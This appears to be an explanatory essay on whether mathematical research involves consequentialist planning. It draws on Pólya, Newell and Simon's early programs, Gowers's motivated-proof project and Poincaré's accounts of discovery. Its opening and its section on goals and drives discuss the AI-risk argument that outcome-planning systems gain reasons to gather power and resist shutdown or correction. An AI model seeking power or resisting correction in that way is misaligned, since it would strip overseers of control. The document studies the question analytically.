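# How Mathematicians Say Research Proceeds, and Whether It Is Planning Toward Outcomes

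## What it would mean for a mathematician to plan

Mathematical research is finding and proving new statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects. Mathematicians have written about how they do it for more than a century, and psychologists and sociologists have since watched some of them work. These accounts disagree about whether mathematicians plan toward outcomes. Some describe a person who knows what she wants to prove and chooses each step for where it will lead. Others describe a person with a trained feel for what to try, or one who plays with whatever looks interesting and finds a theorem along the way.

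People who worry about advanced AI ask whether mathematicians plan toward outcomes because of an influential argument with two steps. The first is that any system able to do very hard intellectual work must choose its actions by their predicted outcomes. The second is that a system that does so in the wider world will have reasons to gather power and resist shutdown. Research mathematics is a good test of the first step because it is very hard and mathematicians have long described how they do it.

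### Conjectures, lemmas and proofs

The sums 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 are all squares. Someone who notices this may guess that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². That guess is a conjecture, a statement its author thinks is probably true but cannot yet prove. Checking more cases makes a conjecture easier to believe but doesn't prove it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41, and a single counterexample like this is enough to disprove a conjecture.

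A proof is an argument that starts from accepted facts and shows that a statement holds in every case. For example, we can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true for n = 1, because the first odd number is 1. If it is true for some n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. It is therefore true for 2, then for 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

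The identity in the middle of that argument is a lemma. *Terminology*, a page of course notes from Lancaster University, calls a lemma a helpful "stepping-stone". A theorem is an important result that someone has proved. There is no logical difference between the two, and a result counts as a lemma because of what its author wants to use it for. A paper full of lemmas is a poor record of a plan, because authors put their lemmas before the theorem whatever order they found them in.

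### Planning, and what resembles it

Consequentialist planning means choosing an action by predicting the outcomes of the options and comparing how good those outcomes are. (Here the word describes how some choices are made, not the moral theory about what makes actions right.) *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a similar definition. Under this definition, a planner needs a model to predict what each option would probably lead to, a ranking of those outcomes, and a search to find options to evaluate, since they aren't given in advance.

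Because forecasts are uncertain, the ranking has to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Suppose a mathematician thinks she has a one in ten chance of proving a full theorem this year and a nine in ten chance of proving a special case. Knowing that she prefers the full theorem doesn't tell her which to work on. If it is worth five times as much to her as the special case, the expected values are 0.5 and 0.9, and she should work on the special case. If it is worth twenty times as much, they are 2 and 0.9, and she should work on the full theorem. She can also search for a plan backward from the theorem she wants. In this method, called backward chaining, she asks what would imply the theorem, then what would imply that, until she reaches something she can do today. Whether she searches forward or backward, she relies on lookahead, which is working out what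 would follow from a step before taking it.

The definition does not restrict what the outcomes are about. A chess program that searches far ahead plans in the full sense, even though it forecasts only what happens on the board. A mathematician can likewise plan toward a goal within mathematics, which she can meet without bringing about any particular state of the outside world.

Much behaviour that looks purposeful fails this definition, most obviously habit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of learning to drive, where a beginner plans each manoeuvre but with practice changes gear without that effort. In the usual neuroscientific account, summarised in the introduction to *Motivational control of habits*, planned action uses an internal model relating actions to future states, while habitual action uses stored values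 of actions without a model. A mathematician who completes the square the moment she sees a quadratic is acting from habit in this sense. She may once have worked out why the move helps, but she no longer forecasts what it will lead to.

A person can also have a subgoal (an intermediate aim, such as a lemma, that helps to reach a further one) without looking ahead, if somebody else has chosen it for them. In *The Effectiveness of a No-Goal Approach in Solving Pythagorean 2-Stage Problems*, Ayres (1998) told one group of schoolgirls to calculate the first unknown side they could in each geometry problem, and only then to calculate x. The girls didn't need to foresee how this subgoal would help them find x, because the experimenter already had.

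Persistence toward a result can also occur without planning. Natural selection has produced spiders that weave webs as if in order to catch prey, without any forecasting. The Arbital entry calls this "pseudoconsequentialism" and also applies the term to a program that plays Pong by repeating whatever won last time. The difference from real planning shows when circumstances change. After people invented birth control, for example, human genes were still the ones the ancestral environment had favoured. If a mathematician keeps returning to one problem for ten years, we can't tell from the ten years alone whether she weighed the alternatives each time or was just unable to leave it alone.

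### Three people and one problem

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tilda are each asked what the first n odd numbers add up to, and why.

Ruth plans how to find a formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers and prove it for every n. She considers starting with an algebraic trick, a picture, or small cases. She knows that small cases won't prove the general result, but she expects them to give her a formula. She expects that she will then only have to show that adding the next odd number takes the formula's value at n to its value at n + 1. So she computes 1, 4, 9, 16, guesses n², and looks for the lemma she already knew she would need.

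Sam has done hundreds of school exercises on evenly spaced numbers. He recognizes them here and writes down the rule for their sum, which is the number of terms times the average of the first and the last. The last term is 2n − 1, so the average is n and the total is n². This takes him one line, and he doesn't think of any other approach.

Tilda doesn't much care about the question on the sheet, but she likes dot patterns. She draws one dot, adds an L of three dots around it to make a 2 × 2 square, then adds an L of five around that. She wonders how many dots the next L will need. An L around an n × n square has n dots along one side, n along the other and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1. So the first dot and the Ls contain successive odd numbers of dots, and together they form a square. She then notices that she has answered the question. This is undirected exploration, work in which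 interest or novelty determines the next step and there is no target result in view.

There is evidence that Tilda's way isn't wasteful, at least for learners. Ayres had fifty-six Year 8 girls in Sydney, in four groups of fourteen, practise on diagrams that required Pythagoras' theorem twice, once for a side shared by two triangles and once for x. One group was told only to find x. Another had no x and was told to calculate as many unknown sides as possible. After twenty minutes everyone moved on to ordinary find-x problems, where the girls who had practised without a target applied the theorem correctly in 85% of their attempts, against 60% for the find-x group. Ayres's explanation is that beginners with a target keep comparing the present state with the goal and choosing a step that reduces the difference, a method called means-ends analysis, and that this constant checking uses up attention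 they need for learning the theorem.

The groups were small, and the 85% is a rate of correct applications of the theorem, so it doesn't mean that these girls got through more problems (they attempted slightly fewer, though the difference was not significant). A bigger reservation is that each diagram had only two unknown sides, so a girl who calculated everything she could would always find x. Open mathematics has far more than two things to calculate, so exploring without a target is much less likely to reach any given theorem.

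### What an observer could see

Someone who collected the three sheets would find a correct answer on each. One sheet would have four worked cases and an identity, another a single line, and the third a lot of dots. Someone who had been in the room would also know how long each person took, and that Tilda drew several things that had nothing to do with odd numbers.

She could not tell whether Ruth looked ahead. Schools drill pupils to try small cases, and a pupil who did this by reflex would have written exactly what Ruth wrote. Sam may have considered a picture for half a second and dropped it. Tilda may have privately believed that pictures help solve sums, in which case she planned her doodling as a way to gain information. Ayres had the same difficulty. He told two of his groups to work forwards or backwards, but conceded that he had little data on whether they did.

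She can learn more by changing the problem. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks its moves up in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, and then the program with the table loses to almost anyone. Suppose our three are given the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 instead of the odd numbers. If Sam applies his rule by reflex, he gets 42 for the first three, but the true total is 36. Ruth does her small cases again, gets 1, 9, 36, 100, recognises the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10, and looks for a new lemma. Tilda may build something out of blocks, or lose interest. This tests rigidity well, but it can't identify planning with certainty, since Sam might know the formula for cubes by heart as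 well.

Psychologists have another test, called outcome devaluation, which changes the value of the result but not the task. They teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food undesirable. If the rat keeps pressing, they count the pressing as habit. Our observer could run the same test by announcing that nobody needs the answer any more. Ruth would presumably stop, Tilda would keep drawing, and Sam would probably finish his line.

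People go on for other reasons too. In several human versions of the experiment, participants ate one of two snacks until they were sick of it, and many still pressed the key that earned it. Some researchers took this as a sign of habits formed in a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar task with 107 students at the University of Málaga, with money as the reward, so that pressing the wrong key meant a loss. Habit-like pressing became much rarer, and the students who still did it were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The team had predicted no separate cluster of habit-like participants but found a small one, and they had not registered the analysis of misunderstandings in advance. Still, the study is a reason for caution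 about Tilda. She may be carrying on because she wants to know why the Ls fit, which is also a goal, though not the one on the sheet.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper on AI systems, goes much further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. That seems too strong for a case as small as this one, since the cubes do distinguish Ruth from a Sam who has only his one rule. But we could run that test because we could write down a neighbouring problem in a minute and knew its answer, and nobody can do that with a research project that took three years.

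### A step, a project, a career

So far the choice has been what to write next on a sheet of paper. Mathematicians also choose what to work on for the coming months and, less deliberately than one might suppose, what sort of mathematician to be, and the smaller choices sit inside the larger ones. The Arbital entry describes a chain in which a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins the money to rent a car to fetch milk. A mathematician could in principle have a similar chain, from a lemma to a theorem to a paper to a permanent job, and could choose the lemma for the sake of the job.

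Few people need to hold the whole chain in mind, and a mathematician may plan at one link but not at another. One might choose her problem carefully, estimating her chances and asking which results would follow, and then work on it by feel, trying whatever her training brings to mind. Another might think six steps ahead in any proof but have drifted between fields for twenty years because of chance conversations with colleagues.

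In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, breaks goal-directed agency into six traits that vary in degree and can occur separately. They include planning, which is considering many possible courses of action, and scale, which is sensitivity to effects distant in space and time. The colleague down the corridor plans a lot but is hardly sensitive to distant effects. Ngo also observes that large results don't require large plans. Humans took over the planet without anyone strategising across centuries, because many individuals each made a slightly better tool or went a little further afield. A branch of mathematics could approach a great theorem in the same way, with nobody in it planning beyond the next paper.

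The scale of planning matters to the AI argument because the kind of outcome changes with it. Within a proof, a mathematician forecasts mathematical results, for example that a bound would give an inequality. Over a career, the outcomes are posts, grants, students and reputation, which are states of the world. Good evidence that mathematicians look ahead from step to step would therefore not settle whether they plan over outcomes in the world, which is the kind of planning that would give a machine a reason to resist correction.

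### One goal or many drives

A mathematician can reliably prove theorems without having "prove this theorem" as an explicit goal in her mind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In the clean kind, one part of the mind holds the goal, and a separate part, made up of knowledge, reasoning and skills, pursues whatever goal is there. In the messy kind, goal-directed behaviour comes from a mix of local rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are abilities. A mathematician of the messy kind might like symmetry, dislike ugly proofs, habitually start from examples and want to outdo a rival. Together these may well lead her to prove the theorem, even though none of them is the wish to prove it.

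Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in the middle. A person given an unfamiliar task can usually reason out a way to do it, which takes something like a general engine. Yet people do much of what they do well by taste, which can work better than reasoning in familiar territory. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in another market. In the messy case, skill and desire also grow together, so nobody could change the goal and keep the ability. If Tilda were offered a salary to do tax law, we shouldn't expect her to show the ingenuity she brings to dots.

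Mathematicians also plan within rules. Ngo remarks that people are far from fully consequentialist, partly because they accept constraints on the kinds of reasoning they will endorse, and mathematics has an unusually strict set of these. A mathematician who refuses to write down a step she can't justify, even when she is sure that no referee would catch it, is following a rule rather than comparing outcomes.

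Messy goal-directedness is now an issue for AI as well. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei objects to the assumption that AI models must pursue a single narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner", and reports that his company, Anthropic, finds them far more psychologically complex than that. He has a commercial interest in the matter, since Anthropic sells such models, but he still thinks a model could arrive at coherent and destructive behaviour by stranger routes. Carlsmith likewise regards messy goal-directedness as compatible with seeking power, and gives human beings as an example. Clean goal-directedness, if it occurs among mathematicians, is probably found where someone else has set the goal, as when a mathematician tries to prove a statement she did not choose.

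## Finding a proof as a search toward a goal: Pólya, Simon and Gowers

A mathematician who sets out to prove a given statement knows from the start what would count as success, so this is where we should most expect to find mathematicians working toward goals. The case that they do comes from George Pólya, who taught problem solving; Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who built some of the first AI programs; and Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician who has spent more than a decade trying to write down how people find proofs. Their accounts are detailed enough to show that the search takes less foresight than one might think.

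### Pólya's questions

George Pólya was a Hungarian mathematician who taught at Stanford. His book *How to Solve It* (1945) is largely a collection of questions for a solver to ask herself when she is stuck. Many of them are about what she is trying to find, such as what the unknown is and whether she knows another problem with the same unknown.

In one of Pólya's examples of working backward, you must bring exactly six quarts of water up from a river with only a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. Pólya starts from the end, with six quarts in the large pail. You could get there by pouring three quarts out of a full large pail, and you could pour out exactly three if the small pail already held one quart. You can get one quart by filling the large pail and pouring off four quarts twice. You then put that quart in the empty small pail, refill the large pail, and top up the small one from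 it. Someone who starts at the river and pours by trial and error can take a long time to find this solution.

He also tells the solver to find a related problem. Suppose she wants the distance between opposite corners of a box. She has already used Pythagoras' theorem to find lengths in right-angled triangles, so she looks for such a triangle with the box's diagonal as one side, and finds one standing on the diagonal of the base. She then applies the theorem twice, as Ayres's schoolgirls did.

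Or she can vary the problem. Suppose she has to draw a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. Pólya drops one condition and asks for only three corners on the triangle. Such squares are easy to draw at any size. If she draws several, she will see that their fourth corners lie on a straight line. That line crosses the remaining side at the corner she needs.

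In these examples, the solver uses the target to decide which quantity to look at and which condition to relax. But Pólya doesn't say how a solver who knows a thousand theorems can recall the right related problem. He leaves that to experience, and a computer program needs something more definite.

### Two programs from the 1950s

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. They took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backward from the statement it had to prove. It first checked whether the statement was an axiom or an earlier theorem with different expressions in place of the variables. If not, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" in which B was the statement, and took A as its subgoal. To prove that A implies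 C, it could also look for a known "A implies B" and then try to prove that B implies C. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave it the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, and it proved 38 of them.

Their next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the method from the subject matter. They modelled it partly on transcripts of students who talked aloud while doing logic exercises. Its method was means-ends analysis, which the beginners in Ayres's experiment seem to have used unprompted. When the program found a difference between the present expression and the goal, it searched a table supplied by the programmers for an operation that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If the operation wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a subgoal.

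Suppose the program has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the wrong side, so the program swaps the two sides of the "and", which gives "(if not P then Q) and R". The right-hand halves now match. The left-hand halves have different connectives, and the table lists a rule that rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q". Only the order of P and Q is still different, so the program swaps them and reaches the goal.

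The program is clearly working toward a goal, but it never works out where it will be three steps later. It only has to detect what is wrong now and look up what usually helps in a table. This method has trouble with problems that require a step away from the goal, such as a sliding puzzle in which a correctly placed tile has to move to let another through. Another weakness is that nobody can supply such a table for research mathematics.

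### Why proofs ought to be nearly impossible to find

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, thinks it is puzzling that anyone finds long proofs at all. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (April 2022), he starts from Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can, for every mathematical statement, either produce a proof or correctly report that there is none. Such an algorithm would let us find out whether any given computer program eventually stops. A program that stops can be proved to stop by writing out its run, so if the algorithm reported no proof, we would know that the program runs for ever. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

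That result concerns proofs of any length. If we ask only for a proof of at most a million symbols, an algorithm can find one, if one exists, by checking every string of up to that length, but this would take absurdly long. Checking a proof is quick, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can find proofs of bounded length quickly in this sense for all statements. Yet, as Gowers says, mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs.

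The search is difficult because the choices multiply with each step. The table shows how many sequences of steps a solver would have to consider in the worst case.

| Options at each step | 20-step proof | 50-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10²⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |
| Two | about 1 million | about 10¹⁵ |
| Two at every fifth step, otherwise one | 16 | 1,024 |

A computer that tested a million sequences a second would need about three million years to find the twenty-step proof if there were ten options at each step, and about one second if there were two. Even with two options at each step, a fifty-step proof would take the same computer about thirty-six years. A person is far slower, so she can find such a proof only if she has just one thing to try at most of the steps. Logic also allows more than ten options at some steps, because a step that introduces a new number or function could introduce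 any of infinitely many.

A good lemma also reduces the search, though the mathematician has to think of it first. If she can find a statement halfway through the twenty steps, then even with ten options at each step she has two searches of 10¹⁰ sequences instead of one of 10²⁰, and the computer would finish both in under six hours.

Gowers's broad answer is that mathematicians consider only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and that the proofs they find have far more structure than the definition of a proof requires. He wonders whether some short statements have bizarre proofs, with no idea in them, that nobody will ever discover because the search would take too long. In his project, he studies what makes the proofs people do find findable, and how people keep the number of options so small with so little backtracking. In an earlier talk on the same question, *How do human mathematicians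 avoid big searches?*, Gowers (2017) described his approach as in the spirit of Pólya, except that he hoped to educate computers.

### Motivated proofs

His more specific answer is that people restrict themselves to moves they have a reason to make. A step without such a reason seems to come from nowhere. *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) defines a motivated proof as a presentation of a proof that makes clear where its ideas come from.

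Textbooks are full of steps that seem to come from nowhere. To show that there is always a prime bigger than n, they usually define N as 1 × 2 × … × n, plus 1. Dividing N by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1, so any prime factor of N must be bigger than n. This proof is correct and very short, but a student may well ask how anyone thought of N. Here is a motivated version.

1. The target is a prime p bigger than n. Nothing on the page suggests a particular p, so we leave it to be chosen later and look for conditions that would give us one.
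2. We need a source of primes. The most familiar fact that supplies them is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. So it is enough to find a number N above 1 whose prime factors are all bigger than n.
3. That will be true if none of 2, 3, …, n divides N, so this becomes the target.
4. We don't see how to avoid all of these divisors at once, so we try a few. A multiple of 2, plus 1, avoids the divisor 2. A multiple of 3, plus 1, avoids 3. To avoid both, we can take a multiple of 6 and add 1.
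5. The same idea works for all of them if we take a common multiple of 2, 3, …, n and add 1. The simplest common multiple to write down is their product, and that gives the textbook's N.

When n is 4 this gives 25, which isn't prime, but its only prime factor is 5. The number N that looked like magic now appears last, as the answer to a question that came up in the earlier steps. Mathematicians and computer scientists use the word "metavariable" for something that one reasons about before choosing it, as we did with p and N.

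*Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (2022), a page on the project's website, represents a search as a series of problem states, each a statement that implies the one before it. The search succeeds when it reaches a statement that is trivially true. We took two such steps when we replaced "find a prime" with "find an N", and then replaced that with "avoid these divisors".

Step 2 is the most open to question, because there we recalled a theorem, and if a solver may recall any theorem she likes, every proof is motivated. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, proposes a condition under which recall is legitimate. The solver must first identify a feature she would like the problem to have, and exactly one known result must provide it at once. He thinks this condition is sufficient and wonders whether, properly worded, it is also necessary.

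Gowers tests it on the Baire category theorem, which often looks like magic to students. Suppose a solver wants a single point that satisfies infinitely many conditions, and she can easily find a point for any one of them. The theorem sometimes guarantees a point that satisfies them all, but only if the points that satisfy each condition are plentiful in a certain technical sense. He thinks an experienced mathematician also remembers a vaguer principle, that it helps if almost every point satisfies each condition. This leads her to check whether the points are plentiful, and then to the theorem. He worries that he could cheat by inventing such a principle whenever he lacks a motivation, but he thinks this explanation would convince an undergraduate who asked how anyone came up with the theorem. That seems to me an accurate description of what teachers say, but it makes the undergraduate's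 satisfaction the test, which is hard to program.

### A program that never goes back

Gowers had already tried to program this with Mohan Ganesalingam. Their paper *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (2016) describes a program that solves elementary problems, mostly about distances and sets of points, and writes up the solutions in English. The program keeps a list of assumptions and a list of targets, the statements it still has to prove. It also has a library of background facts and an ordered list of 27 moves. It makes the first move on the list that applies, then starts again from the top.

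The moves are ordered roughly by safety. Moves that delete finished targets and used-up assumptions, or that only tidy a statement, rank near the top. Moves that draw conclusions from the assumptions come next, followed by moves that work backward from a target. Creating a metavariable, which the authors say people treat as a last resort, ranks below most of these. Unpacking a definition ranks fairly low because it can prevent a shorter argument that uses the concept without unpacking it. Some moves are also restricted. For instance, the program can work backward from a target using a result with several premises only if it already has all but one of them.

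The paper follows the program through a proof that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if, for each point in it, all points within some distance are also in the set. The program starts by assuming that A and B are open, and its target is to prove that their overlap is open. No deduction is available, so it expands the target using the definition of open. It then has a point x in the overlap and must find a distance δ such that every point closer to x than δ is also in the overlap.

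The program records that x is in A and in B. Since A is open, every point closer to x than some distance η is in A, and the program then deletes the facts it has just used. It does the same for B, with a distance θ. Nothing else follows, so it treats δ as a metavariable and supposes that some point y is closer to x than δ. To show that y is in A, it is enough that y is closer to x than η, and for B it is enough that y is closer than θ. Both will be true if δ is no bigger than either η or θ. The library contains the result that the smaller of two positive numbers has this property, which completes the proof.

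The program can't undo a move, so it stops if it gets stuck. Ganesalingam and Gowers designed it this way because they wanted to begin with routine problems, which they define as those where people don't consciously backtrack. They concede that it solves nothing beyond the reach of existing provers, but it takes less than a millisecond on its eight test problems.

In 2013 they tested whether its write-ups could pass for human ones. An undergraduate and a PhD student each wrote up solutions to the same five problems that the program had solved. Gowers posted all fifteen solutions on his blog and asked readers to comment and to rate their clarity and style. Nobody suspected that a computer had written any of them, though readers preferred the human versions for most of the problems. He then revealed that a program had written one solution to each problem and asked readers to say which. Each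 problem drew at least 300 votes, and about half the voters typically chose correctly. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so readers could tell to some extent, perhaps because the program ended its proofs with "we are done".

This is good evidence about the prose but only indirect evidence about the thinking. The program's text follows its moves closely, so readers at least saw a sequence of steps that didn't strike them as strange. But a person had to choose the library for each problem. When a referee tried the program on a new problem, it failed until the authors added a rule about sequences to the library. They say that with every available result in the library, the program might prove something elementary by quoting something more advanced. So the person who chose the library did some of the pruning that the program seems to do.

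### How far ahead the solver looks

In this account the solver has a goal but does very little lookahead. The program takes the first move available, whereas consequentialist planning requires predicting what several moves would lead to and comparing the results. Its forward deductions don't depend on the target, which Ganesalingam and Gowers say is safe only because routine problems contain little irrelevant information. They add that people who face many possible deductions often switch to working backward.

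The foresight went into designing the program. Its designers worked through many problems by hand, noting which moves seemed appropriate, and changed the order in which the program tries moves when that order led to bad choices. In effect, they estimated in advance how likely each kind of move was to lead to a dead end, so that the program wouldn't have to. A mathematician's training may do something similar for her. She has seen hundreds of existence problems, and now leaves the unknown to be chosen later without asking whether this will help. This is close to habit in the sense of the previous section, though she uses it to reach a goal.

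A proof also differs from the water problem, in which you can work through all the pourings in your head before you touch a pail. In a proof, replacing one target with another is itself part of the work. Looking ahead would mean asking what the new target will allow before deciding to adopt it.

Gowers does allow some of this, conceding that it may be unrealistic to motivate every move before making it. He would permit a small search in which one further step confirms that a branch was good. He also suggests that a solver who is stuck might restate her target more abstractly, until only a few general methods fit it. She would then have a strategy before she had any steps, which is planning in a fuller sense. But all of this concerns a goal within mathematics, and none of the moves on the program's list refers to anything outside the problem.

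### Exercises and research

The obvious objection is that this describes homework rather than research. Someone who sets an exercise knows that the statement is true and that the student has the tools to prove it, but a researcher doesn't know either of these things.

The program has trouble once a problem leaves room for invention. Ganesalingam and Gowers give the example of finding an infinite set of positive whole numbers in which no two different members add up to a third. The odd numbers work, since two odd numbers have an even sum, and so do the powers of 2. People find such examples without much trouble, but Ganesalingam and Gowers say that getting a program to do so will take a great deal of work. Even the proofs of standard theorems can be hard to motivate. Gowers (2022), in *Minutes*, reports that his group tried to motivate the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous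 curve that goes from below a line to above it must cross the line. One member found it easiest to motivate a proof that keeps halving an interval, but had difficulty explaining why one would think of looking at the limit of the left-hand endpoints.

Zhangir Azerbayev, a machine-learning researcher, doubted from the start that the rules could be written down. In *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022), he argues that hand-written rules have failed in vision, language and board games because each new rule exposes more cases that the rules don't cover. He adds that if the human method were simple enough to state, books like Pólya's would have started a research programme that described it in ever greater detail, and mostly they haven't. I think this is a strong objection to Gowers's plan for a program.

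It does less to weaken the claim that people search toward targets, because a sense of what is promising can guide a search even if nobody can put that sense into rules.

Gowers's later project is somewhat less explicit. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), he invites mathematicians to enter proofs through an interface that doesn't let them type. They select expressions on the screen, choose from short menus, or accept suggestions, so anyone who needs an unexpected object has to generate it from what is already there. One possible move is to ask a related question, and Gowers credits Pólya with stressing the two most common kinds, more general questions and more specific ones. To decide whether recalling a theorem is obvious enough to allow, his rule of thumb is to check whether it is among the first things ChatGPT suggests. This is practical, but it leaves the hardest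 part of the original question to a system that learned what is relevant from a vast number of texts.

He hopes for around 1,000 entries within two years, including some proofs that seem to rely on magic. One candidate is Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt's solution of the cap-set problem, whose use of polynomials seems to come from nowhere. In March 2026 the platform was still a very preliminary prototype, so it is not yet clear whether research-level proofs can be broken into moves like these.

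Research also requires judgements that the program never has to make. Gowers (2023) observes that solving a hard problem takes a lot of time, so a mathematician has to judge which statements are probably true, which are likely to have easy proofs, and which would have interesting consequences. He recalls spending a long time early in his career trying and failing to prove a theorem about Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space) that would have settled a famous open problem. These judgements are forecasts, and mathematicians use them to choose between options. So mathematicians look ahead when they decide which statement to work on, even though they hardly do so in the individual steps, much as in the earlier example of the full theorem and the special case.

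Some of a researcher's moves make sense only as ways to learn something. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes a mathematician searching for an object with a certain property. She writes down a guess that she expects to fail, so that she can see how it fails and correct the next one. She may also try to prove that no such object exists, hoping the attempt will show her where to look for one. Both moves are still directed at finding the object, but she makes them for their value of information, the expected gain from learning something before she has to choose.

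Gowers thinks these methods depend on a "nose" for whether one is making progress, and he still calls the human ability to prune the search mysterious. He wrote this in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. He suspects that language models succeed partly by trying many ideas that people would reject as unlikely. If so, people prune ruthlessly because they are slow, and a fast enough machine can find some proofs without doing so.

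Motivated proofs are also uncertain evidence of how research goes. When Gowers meets a proof with an idea that seems to come from nowhere, he thinks very hard until he can give a plausible account of how somebody might have had it. Such an account shows that a person could have reached the idea by reasonable steps, but not that the discoverer did. He decided against asking mathematicians for their recollections, partly because it can be hard to remember where an idea came from even a few seconds after having it. He compares this to a dream fading on waking.

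## Ideas that arrive after work has stopped: Poincaré and Hadamard

Gowers distrusts mathematicians' memories of where their ideas came from, but the most famous account of a mathematical discovery is such a memory. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, a lecture he gave to the Psychological Society in Paris in 1908, Henri Poincaré described how he had found a new class of functions as a young man. He said that several of the decisive ideas came when he wasn't working, one of them as he stepped onto an omnibus. If research often goes like this, mathematicians don't choose some of its most important steps, and it isn't obvious how they could plan them.

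### What Poincaré remembered

The functions Poincaré found repeat themselves, as the sine function does every 2π along a line. Elliptic functions, which mathematicians already knew well, repeat in two directions on a plane. They divide the plane into identical parallelograms and take the same values on each. Poincaré's functions, which he later named Fuchsian after the German mathematician Lazarus Fuchs, repeat in a more complicated way. We can picture them on the half of the plane above a horizontal line, which they divide into infinitely many curved tiles that look smaller and smaller toward the line. Formulas of the type (az + b)/(cz + d) carry one tile onto another, and the function takes the same value at matching points.

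For two weeks Poincaré tried to prove that no such functions could exist. He sat at his table for an hour or two every day and tried many combinations without success. Then one evening he drank black coffee, which he didn't usually do, and couldn't sleep. He felt ideas rise in crowds and collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of these functions exists, those that come from the hypergeometric series (a long-studied family of infinite sums). He says he worked that night in spite of himself.

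Poincaré took the next step deliberately. He wanted to write his new functions as one infinite series divided by another, as one can with elliptic functions. He asked what properties the two series must have if they existed, and then constructed them without difficulty. The solver in the proof about primes used the same method, reasoning about an unknown object before choosing it.

He then left Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. At Coutances, as he stepped onto an omnibus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the Fuchsian functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to this. He felt perfectly certain of it and went on with a conversation. When he got home, he checked the idea to satisfy his conscience.

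Non-Euclidean geometry, in the form Poincaré meant, allows a line to have more than one parallel through a given point. We can draw it on the same half of the plane if we measure a short length by dividing its ordinary length by its height above the boundary line. If we stretch everything away from a point on that boundary so that ordinary lengths double, heights double too, and the new lengths don't change. The stretch therefore moves figures without changing their size in this geometry. Poincaré had realised that the same is true of every transformation that carries one of his tiles onto another. The tiles that seem to shrink toward the boundary are all the same size in this geometry, so his functions repeat over them as they would over an ordinary tiled floor. He could then use what geometers already knew about this geometry to study the functions.

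Next he worked on some questions about whole numbers, with little success, and didn't suspect that they had anything to do with his functions. Disgusted, he went to the seaside for a few days and thought about something else. On a walk along the cliff he had another idea, as brief, sudden and certain as the one on the omnibus. Poincaré saw that the substitutions that leave the value of expressions such as x² + y² − z² unchanged are also movements of the non-Euclidean plane. One such substitution replaces x, y and z with x − 2y + 2z, 2x − y + 2z and 2x − 2y + 3z. It turns 3, 4, 5 into 5, 12, 13, and the expression is 0 for both.

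Back at Caen he worked out the consequences, again deliberately. The substitutions gave him new families of transformations, and so Fuchsian functions of kinds he hadn't known about. He set out to construct all of them, in what he compares to a siege, and took all the outer defenses but one. More work only showed him the difficulty more clearly. He then had to leave for his military service at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris. One day in the street, the solution suddenly came to him. He left it alone until his service was over, found that he had all the pieces, and wrote the final memoir in one go.

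The four ideas that came to Poincaré unbidden related in quite different ways to what he was trying to do. In the street he got the answer to a question he had been asking for some time, while on the omnibus and on the cliff he got answers to questions he hadn't asked. The sleepless night led him to the opposite of what he had spent a fortnight trying to prove. His work at the table may have given him the subject he thought about that night, but it can't have given him that result to aim for.

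Poincaré told this story about twenty-eight years later, and a few documents from the time allow a partial check. In 1880 he entered a competition run by the Academy of Sciences in Paris and afterwards sent in three supplements, which the historian Jeremy Gray described in 1982. The supplement dated June 1880 already contains the link with non-Euclidean geometry, so he had that idea early, as the story requires. But the supplement doesn't show whether the idea came to him as he boarded the omnibus or earlier, at his desk.

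### Hooked atoms and a sense of beauty

Poincaré's explanation starts from much the same puzzle as Gowers's, that there are far too many combinations of ideas to examine. Almost all are worthless, yet the worthless ones hardly ever enter a mathematician's mind. Poincaré compares the conscious mind to a second-round examiner who meets only the candidates who passed the first round.

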